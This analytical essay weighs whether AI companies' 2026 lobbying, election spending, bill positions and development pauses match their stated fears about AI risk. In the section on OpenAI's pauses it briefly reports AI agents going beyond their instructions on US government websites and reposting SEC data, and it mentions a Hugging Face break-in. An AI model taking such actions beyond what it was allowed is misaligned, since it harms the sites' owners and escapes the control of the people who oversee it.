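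Anthropic's draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and stronger in others. Hashim credits it with better provisions on company security, on models that escape their developer's control, and on automated AI research. But the FRONTIER Act set standards and licensing requirements for outside evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would have let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would then compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. The draft also barred the Commerce Department from setting standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only a new act of Congress could have added them.

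To block a model, the department would have had to persuade a federal court, which could halt the model for 45 days (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. Hashim reports that it would also have to weigh the harm an order would cause to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market.

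Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, compared this to courts' existing emergency powers over dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz replied that in workplace cases a court can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer, and that workplace dangers are ordinary, while a mistake with a frontier model might be irreversible.

Amodei has since given a better argument for using courts. In the December post he says that an agency that can block models at will never has to follow a rigorous procedure, and may approve them less strictly than one that must justify its decisions to a judge. A rule that sounds lenient can therefore be strict in practice. This argument supports making the department give its reasons, but not telling the court to consider the downsides of blocking a model and not those of releasing it.

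He also concedes that the draft's preemption clause was too broad and that Anthropic should not have made the text look like a complete bill. He says he had not read it because he did not regard it as a serious attempt to pass a law. But Bot Mutiny reports that an Anthropic spokesperson had told Politico in October that "these are sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". That statement contradicts the claim that the text was not even a first draft.

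Cimino's claim about preemption is also doubtful. He said that Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. But in June 2025, Amodei was willing to let a transparency standard supersede those laws. The company's position on preemption became stricter in late 2026.

Anthropic was the first large AI company to put a real power to block releases into a detailed legislative proposal. In the same December post, Amodei makes the broader claim that Anthropic was the first to support testing with such a power. That is not true if we count the licensing that Altman and Microsoft both proposed in 2023.

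### The Senate talks of September 2026

Meanwhile, Senators Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were working on a different bill. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* on 14 September that OpenAI was the company most supportive of these talks. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical and feared that the outcome would let the industry police itself. Five days earlier, OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules. If the critics were right about the bill, OpenAI's support for the talks would conflict with that call, but the senators had not published a text, so outsiders could not check.

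House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves, and Trump called the concerns about AI a hoax, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). But a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the Energy Department to test advanced models, including for loss of control. Another, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require every powerful model to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. An executive who had just asked for strict rules could have endorsed either bill by name, as Musk had done with SB 1047.

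By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that their committee would not act before the election, and Cruz said the two parties had not agreed on the bill. The companies' disagreement can't have helped, but Trump's opposition would probably have stopped a strict bill anyway.

### Speech compared with bill positions

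The table compares each position with what the company or its leader generally asked for that year, or in the nearest year with a clear statement. "Weaker" means the company wanted the bill or rule to require less than its general statements implied. A dash means there is too little to compare.

| Text | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Musk or xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2022–23 | Asked for a narrower scope: **weaker** | – | Asked for a narrower scope: equal | – | – |
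| SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed: **weaker** | Qualified support after amendments: **stricter** | Raised concerns: equal | Raised concerns: equal | Supported: equal |
| White House consultation, March 2025 | Preemption and a voluntary partnership: equal | Federal testing capacity, export controls: **weaker** | Preemption: equal | Freedom for open models: equal | – |
| Moratorium on state laws, 2025 | Wanted one light federal approach: equal | Opposed: equal | Lobbied for it: equal | Lobbied for it: equal | – |
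| EU code of practice, 2025 | Signed: equal | Signed: equal | Signed: equal | Refused: equal | Signed one chapter: – |
| SB 53, 2025 | Asked for other ways to comply: equal | Supported: equal | Did not endorse: equal | Did not endorse: equal | – |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Supported the final version: **stricter** | No position at first: **weaker**; then supported: equal | – | – | – |
| SB 315, 2026 | Praised it: equal | Helped to pass it: equal | – | – | – |
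| Executive order, June 2026 | "Gets the balance right": **weaker** | Welcomed it, wanted more: equal | – | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Called the draft productive: equal | Wanted preemption only with a rigorous law: equal | – | – | – |
| Anthropic's draft bill, autumn 2026 | – | Wrote it: **weaker** | – | – | – |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Most supportive: unclear without a text | Sceptical: equal | – | – | – |

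Anthropic's position on SB 1047 counts as "stricter" only in comparison with what it asked for later. In August 2024 it cautiously favoured the bill, rated 4, and in October, after the veto, it asked for rules rated 2. Its position on the bill was no stricter than Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony, and its amendments weakened the bill.

OpenAI's largest mismatch between stated beliefs and policy positions is also over SB 1047, which it opposed in 2024, a year after Altman had asked for a licensing agency. The defence that he wanted rules only for models above a threshold doesn't help much, because the bill applied only to very expensive models. OpenAI said it preferred a binding federal law, but by 2025 it had stopped asking for one. It did ask for one in June 2026, but if the company meant what it said in 2024, the delay of almost two years needs explaining.

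Two of Anthropic's three weaker positions come from documents it wrote for federal officials. It was firmer in California, where a strict law had more chance of passing. This fits Amodei's explanation that the company asks for the strongest law it thinks can pass. It fits the idea that positions follow political power almost as well, because what can pass depends on who is in power. The two explanations can be tested against Amodei's promise of 7 December that Anthropic would support bills, or try to amend them, according to how well they match his five principles. If Anthropic supports a strict bill that has little chance of passing, political power will be a poor explanation.

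Google and Meta have no mismatches in the table. They had asked for few binding rules, so opposing one did not contradict their earlier positions. Their record is more consistent than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, but a company that wanted no regulation at all would also have no mismatches.

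## Lobbying and election spending

Lobbyists and election campaigns cost much more than a letter about a bill, so spending on them shows which outcomes AI companies and their leaders wanted enough to pay for.

### Federal lobbying

OpenAI and Anthropic spent little on federal lobbying in 2023, about $260,000 and $280,000 respectively. In 2024 OpenAI spent $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000, and in 2025 each spent about $3 million. In the first half of 2026 OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* describes a further spike in the third quarter.

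Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than newer AI companies. Meta's total rose from $19.3 million in 2023 to $26.29 million in 2025, when it spent more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and $5.9 million in the third. Alphabet spent $13.1 million in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in previous years. Nvidia spent only $640,000 in 2024 but millions in 2025, while the US government was deciding which chips Nvidia could sell to China. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic was outspending Nvidia by the second quarter of 2026.

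Companies must report each quarter how much they spent on lobbying and which subjects, bills and agencies their lobbyists dealt with. They don't have to say which side they took or how much they spent on each subject. In 2025 Meta and Anthropic could both have listed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, though Meta supported it and Anthropic opposed it. Meta also lobbies on privacy and child safety, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $26 million it spent on lobbying concerned frontier AI.

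The same problem arises with antitrust. Ashley Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that the AI labs were lobbying on antitrust law in the third quarter. They may have wanted permission to slow down together, which Amodei says would make everyone safer and Sacks says would create a cartel. The lobbying forms would look the same whether the labs' aim was safety or a cartel.

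### The committees in the 2026 midterms

Election spending is easier to interpret because committees must report which candidates they supported or opposed. Most of the AI money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Several work alongside non-profits that can keep their donors secret.

Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future began in August 2025 with a plan to spend $100 million on politicians friendly to AI. The group wants light regulation and a single national framework that overrides state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's tracker of election filings, reports that the group had raised $80.8 million by late November 2026. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each.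 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them.

Public First is its main opponent. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the network in November 2025 to support candidates who want AI safety rules. Its parent, a non-profit called Public First Action, said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that and gave another $20 million in July. Most of the other donors are unknown.

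Meta set up its own committees to influence state elections. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* listed four of them in June 2026, including two dormant ones that held $45 million and $20 million. The strategist who runs the $45 million committee said states needed legislators who would "champion our tech future", Quartz reported. The committees are consistent with Meta's lobbying for a moratorium on state laws, and they let it defend its interests in the states as well as in Congress.

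| Network | Main known funders | Raised | Spent on candidates | Largest efforts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and Horowitz, $50M; the Brockmans, $25M | $80.8M in filings | $37.3M by late November | Against Alex Bores, $8.2M; for Darline Graham, $5.2M |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40M, not for elections; Anthropic staff | $80M by June, by its own account | $23.3M by 22 October | For Bores, $13.2M; for Valerie Foushee, $1.6M |
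| Meta's committees | Meta | At least $65M | $1.9M by June | State races in Texas and Illinois |

The two networks claim to have raised more than anyone can confirm. In April, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its affiliated non-profit may hold some of the unconfirmed money. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

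A newer group, Innovation Council Action, pledged about $100 million to support deregulation. In July, The Next Web (2026) included Elon Musk among the group's reported donors. If he contributed, he was funding opposition to the kind of oversight he has wanted since 2014. Two months after that report, he endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, so the donation would not be evidence of his views by then.

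### The results

Neither network's spending achieved much in the November elections. Leading the Future spent more on Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive general election. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost.

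A committee can claim a high success rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself, won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its roughly $10 million for the general election on safe seats. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. The network finished with just over $20 million, which it can spend on future elections.

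### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, a safe seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him through Think Big, its committee for Democratic races. Public First spent $13.2 million supporting him, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. That was more than half of what its super PACs had spent on candidates by late October.

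Leading the Future helped defeat Bores in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported AI rules and had campaigned on AI safety. The election did not affect the RAISE Act, the AI law Bores wrote, because Governor Hochul had already signed it.

The campaign makes more sense as a warning to other politicians. White told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, but that the winning side could use its victory to influence other candidates (*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, Michigan Public, 2026). A legislator thinking of sponsoring a bill like RAISE now knows that it could bring $8 million in attacks, but also $13 million in support, which weakens the threat. Bores said that the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue.

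The campaign is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's support for the final version of the RAISE Act in December 2025. A committee that had received almost a third of its money from OpenAI's president and his wife then spent months trying to keep the act's co-author out of Congress.

### What the advertisements were about

Voters saw little of the argument over AI regulation. Leading the Future's Republican committee spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober, a congressional candidate in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the advertisement praised his support for technology investment to defeat China but did not explicitly mention AI. In New York, Think Big attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the immigration authorities. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was a backer of Leading the Future.

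Public First also chose popular subjects for its advertisements. It planned advertisements about protecting children online for Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee. Its advertisements for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska were about keeping AI chips away from China, according to The Spokesman-Review. In its July statement, by contrast, Anthropic (2026) wanted governments to be able to slow or block the release of dangerous models.

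Campaign consultants use whatever moves voters, and few people choose a member of Congress for her views on model testing, so the subjects of the advertisements aren't good evidence that the funders were hiding their real aims. But a candidate who wins after an advertisement about child safety has no mandate to require licenses for frontier models. The committees' choice of candidates is better evidence of what their funders wanted, and by that measure both networks mostly did what their founders said they would.

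### Company money and personal money

OpenAI gives nothing to super PACs or political non-profits. In a February 2026 memo, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told staff that the company wanted to keep control of its own political spending and that they could support whomever they liked (Hadas Gold, *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*, CNN). In June OpenAI added that Brockman's involvement with Leading the Future was personal, that the company did not direct the group, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI".

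Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action on condition that none of it be used to influence the election of any candidate. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* explains that this condition surprised people who had treated the gift as campaign money. The condition has a limited effect if Public First Action would have paid for public education anyway, because each dollar from Anthropic then frees a dollar from another donor for elections. Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to the committee that backed Bores, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

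In May, seven weeks before the New York primary, Amodei personally gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, with no such condition. Transformer found that by mid-October, people who worked at Anthropic had given $5.29 million to AI-related political groups and candidates, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Bores.

It is fair to defend a company by separating its money from its executives' money, since OpenAI can't stop its president from spending his own savings. But that doesn't defend Brockman or Amodei. A personal gift is better evidence of the donor's views than a company's gift, because the donor doesn't need a board's approval or have to compromise with colleagues.

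### Greg Brockman

The Brockmans made their gift on 12 September 2025, and Leading the Future said they would give another $25 million in 2026. In May 2026 OpenAI employees questioned Lehane about the group at a staff meeting, Inc. (2026) reported. That month Brockman said in an interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. In June he told staff on Slack that he had no plans to give more and felt "terrible" that the group had become such a distraction for employees. The public learned of this only on 30 September, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely (2026) attributes Brockman's decision to pressure from staff.

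Two months later, Brockman and Altman called for limits on superintelligence. The Business Index's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Wants AI Safeguards Yet His $25 Million Backs Candidates* (2026) had already contrasted Brockman's donation with the safety accord he signed in the autumn.

A donor could consistently want limits on superintelligence and oppose state AI laws if he thought that fifty state laws would slow down useful products and that only national or international limits could make superintelligence safer. Leading the Future's support for a national framework fits this view if he expected the framework to include strict rules for the most powerful models. But the RAISE Act covered only frontier developers, so a donor who wanted limits on those developers had little reason to fund a campaign against its author. Brockman's remark about spending decisions may have referred to that campaign,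 though he did not say so.

He could also have changed his mind. The July break-in at Hugging Face might explain why he signed the November statement, but he stopped giving in June, before the break-in. He cited the effect on his colleagues, rather than a new view of regulation, as his reason for stopping. The $25 million remains the largest sum he is known to have spent on AI policy, and he spent it to support lighter rules. The November statement did not specify a limit or commit him to any spending. Giving the second $25 million to a campaign for binding limits would be much stronger evidence that his position had changed.

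### What each funder stands to gain

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, and the Associated Press reported that the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. A law that changed that value by 1 per cent would gain or lose its shareholders about $17.5 billion, more than 400 times what the company has given Public First Action. Anthropic could therefore rationally spend $40 million on politics for purely commercial reasons, even with only a small chance of affecting the law.

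It is less clear which law would raise Anthropic's share price. A legal power to block releases could delay the company's best model and cost it billions. It could also slow rivals who publish their models openly, and reassure hospitals and banks that are nervous about buying AI. Since the sale, Amodei has had to consider public shareholders who may want growth more than caution, but he published his strictest proposal only eleven days after it.

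OpenAI's position is similar, because it also sells access to closed models. Andreessen Horowitz profits when the companies it invests in grow, and many of them are startups that would struggle with fifty sets of state rules. Meta would have to follow those rules for chatbots in apps that billions of people use, and a duty to test models could restrict its open releases. A law that slowed training could reduce Google's and Microsoft's sales of computing power and Nvidia's sales of chips.

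In nearly every case, the funders paid for policy that suited both their stated beliefs and their businesses. Andreessen says AI is safe and invests in companies that build it, while Amodei says it is dangerous and runs a company that might gain from regulation. Either man might well have donated even if he cared only about profit, so the donations are weak evidence that he believes what he says about risk. A donation is, however, much better evidence than a speech that the donor wanted the policy.

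The gifts are also small relative to revenue, which limits what can be inferred from them. At Anthropic's August rate, $40 million is less than six hours of revenue, and the company's lobbying spending for the first half of the year is less than half an hour of revenue.

Donations are better evidence of belief when they go against the donor's interests. Stan noted that some OpenAI employees promised in July to give a combined total of over $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future. Many OpenAI employees own shares in the company, and stricter rules could reduce the value of those shares. The employees may also have wanted to repair OpenAI's reputation, but they had promised money to oppose a group that the company's president had funded.

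## What the companies did when caution was costly

Political donations are a minor expense for companies of this size, but delaying a model or turning down a customer can cost them billions. An executive who accepts such a loss without being forced to gives better evidence that he believes his warnings. That condition excludes some well-known cases. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 because the Commerce Department required it to, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to.

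### Models and sales given up

Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 and did not release it. Its leaders have since said that they wanted more time for safety tests and did not want to set off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company, while Claude went on sale the following March. Anthropic had no bill to promote in 2022 and hardly any revenue to protect, so the delay is some of the best evidence that it acted on its stated beliefs about risk. But no outsider could check how ready the model was, and a company that small might have struggled to serve millions of users.

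In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and repair flaws in important software. The restriction was publicly visible, and Anthropic gave up the income from other customers. However, it may also have lacked the chips to serve them all, and calling a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity.

Earlier that year Anthropic had fallen out with the US Defense Department, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The refusal put at risk a contract worth up to $200 million, and the government declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to other military contractors. The refusal is hard to explain as deference to political power. But the dispute was about how customers use AI, and a company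 could refuse those uses without believing that AI might escape human control.

### OpenAI's pauses and its postponed share sale

OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September 2026. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that it did so hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI had also paused training in July, after the Hugging Face break-in. In September it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and said it expected to pause again.

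OpenAI says the September pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage. But it set no measurable condition for resuming and left that decision to itself. A company that cared only about money might also have paused, because another break-in could have brought lawsuits and a crackdown. OpenAI could also keep selling what it had already trained. Within days, it announced a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

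Altman's decision not to sell OpenAI shares to the public in 2026 is easier to verify, since everyone can see that no sale took place. He said OpenAI would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". Anthropic's public sale in November raised $81 billion, so OpenAI may have given up a good deal of money by waiting. But it could still turn to private investors, and Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from them at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

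The postponement also spared OpenAI from having to describe the break-in and the legal risks that followed in a prospectus, at a time when investors might have paid less because of them. Still, Altman's reason makes sense, because public shareholders can press a company to release models quickly. Anthropic accepted that pressure. It warned investors in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and went ahead with the sale, so OpenAI was the more cautious of the two on this point.

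### The cost of a six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

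Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, or $7.5 billion every six weeks. Most of that was never at risk, because the existing models stayed on sale. The delay postpones only the extra revenue that the new model would have brought in. Suppose the new model would raise revenue by 20 per cent, and its release slips by the same six weeks:

$65 billion × (6 ÷ 52) × 0.20 = $1.5 billion

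The cost is about $0.4 billion if the new model would raise revenue by 5 per cent, and about $3.8 billion if it would raise revenue by 50 per cent. These figures are too low if customers leave for a rival and never return, or if revenue has grown much since August, and too high if the security work would have delayed the release anyway.

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is almost half of Anthropic's lead over the next American company. Amodei thinks American companies seldom lead China by more than six to twelve months, and six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of that. However, Anthropic can keep improving its existing models through reinforcement learning during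 the delay, so it does not lose a full six weeks of progress.

Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, adding roughly a quarter of a trillion dollars to the company's value. Other news may explain some of the rise, but on that evidence it is hard to call the delay a sacrifice for shareholders. The announcement also came after the public sale, so a bad reaction could no longer reduce what Anthropic received for its shares.

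The security work is weak evidence of fear, because a company that had no fear of AI would also want to stop thieves from copying its most valuable asset. Moving 100 people off frontier work is stronger evidence, especially if they don't move back in January. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, had already argued in September that Anthropic uses existential risk as marketing and that slowing the frontier protects the company from competitors. The share price fits his view, but a slowdown that only Anthropic observes would not give it that protection.

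The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to build later ones probably delays its research much less. Suppose a new model makes research 20 per cent faster than the old one. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do work that would take 11.7 days with the new one (14 ÷ 1.2), so they lose 2.3 days. With the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone, they would lose 10 to 15 days for each new model. If new models instead double the speed of research, researchers lose 7 days in a 14-day wait and 30 to 45 days in the longer one.

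### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Outsiders can't normally see whether a company has paused training or observed a waiting period. Evaluators embedded in the company could tell them, and Anthropic has gone some way towards allowing this. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR staff had been working there since 12 August, a month before Amodei made the promise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and took no payment.

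METR's best estimate was that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. So Anthropic was speeding up while Amodei was asking everyone to slow down. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

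In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said its research had "not yet" sped up by a factor of 2. In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate was just under 2, and it considered a speed-up above 2 plausible. The public statement was accurate as a central estimate, but readers could not tell how near the threshold was, and they found out only because someone outside the company had read both versions.

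Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in certain categories and decides what belongs in them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. Withholding it makes sense if faster rivals are dangerous, but it would make just as much sense for a company that only wanted to protect trade secrets.

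Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share is far more than it has spent on politics. But Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a report that frightened those businesses could reduce its revenue.

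Evaluators with this kind of access can catch problems that ordinary tests miss. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the break-in supports its argument. Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI and added that the company did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

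### Promises that became conditional

Both companies had meanwhile loosened their own safety rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards they require. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax those requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. It also removed mass persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks.

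Anthropic's responsible scaling policy changed more. In May 2025, days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated attacks by insiders. In February 2026 it dropped a promise, made in the original 2023 policy, to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. Under the new version, Anthropic will delay development if it is ahead of its rivals and sees a significant risk of catastrophe, but it need not keep waiting once it loses its lead. Jared Kaplan told TIME that it made little sense to make such promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

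Anthropic weakened its promise a month after Amodei wrote that real danger was much nearer than in 2023. Competition can explain this, since a chief executive who would slow down only if rivals did too has no reason to promise more. But the old promise would have been hardest to keep when competitors were catching up, and the revision removed that case, leaving a promise to be careful when that is easiest for Anthropic.

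The new policy added a requirement for regular risk reports, some with outside reviews. In the first review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of later evidence about the model. The public might never have learned of these problems under the old policy.

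### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. Others joined later. In 2025 the researcher Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen signatories on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting weights, the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. A company that protects its weights well but discloses nothing about it would also score zero, so these figures measure openness better than safety.

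At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Musk's xAI published a draft in time and said a revised version would follow within three months, but the revision took about six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. A group of British legislators accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google and xAI lost little by being late, since no penalty applied.

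The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, has independent experts grade AI companies on their safety practices. In December 2025 the experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people. The institute wants AI development to slow down and might choose harsh criteria, but this would lower every company's grade and not explain the order. The order mostly matches how much the companies' leaders say they fear AI. The exception is Musk, who has warned about AI for longer than the other leaders but runs xAI, one of the lowest-graded companies.

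### The White House Accord

The newest set of promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Huang signed for Nvidia, Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Amodei for Anthropic and Brockman for OpenAI, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. The one-page document has four parts:

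1. Each company sets up internal controls that track dangerous capabilities, check alignment and block cyberattacks by its models.
2. A dedicated team runs those controls.
3. An outside auditor checks that they work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the team, reads the auditors' reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

None of the four commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no legal penalty. It mentions possible future laws, and the White House was considering giving the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

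We can infer very little about any of the executives from their signatures. Deutscher notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. Huang, who wants no new laws, signed the same document as Amodei, who wants a regulator that can stop AI training.

A company's later actions are more informative. Anthropic cited the accord two weeks later, when it announced METR's access, and METR's November reports are the most detailed public example so far of the outside checking that the accord calls for. But Anthropic had promised that access before the accord existed, so the accord probably didn't cause it. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. The accord would matter more if those standards specified what auditors should look for and required them to publish their findings.

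### Are the steps too small to count?

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would answer that none of this comes close to what the danger requires. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate one. Six weeks is very short by comparison. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits Anthropic with bold stands at substantial cost, but says that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not do enough.

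Amodei replies that his "race to the top" works better when Anthropic is in the lead, though he thinks it still works to some extent from behind. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, but says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) thinks the strategy is deeply flawed but grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' practices. Altman's promise to copy the embedded evaluators within hours is a good example of such an improvement, if OpenAI keeps it.

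The objection is stronger as a criticism of the plan than as evidence of insincerity. Someone who feared AI but thought that stopping alone would only hand the lead to a less careful company might take the same steps. But a company could use this reasoning to excuse almost any amount of racing, since it can always say that it will need its influence later. That influence would be of little use if the company had lost its lead by then. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month of lead left when it reaches the most powerful AI it can control, which is when its plan needs a long pause.

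The reply explains why Anthropic doesn't stop for a year, but it is less convincing as a reason for waiting only 14 days when Amodei wants the law to require at least 60. If a new model speeds up research by 20 per cent, waiting the extra 46 days would set Anthropic back about eight days per model, and it has just shown that it can withstand a delay of six weeks. If new models double the speed of research, the setback would be 23 days, which strengthens both the commercial argument for a shorter wait and the case for a longer one.

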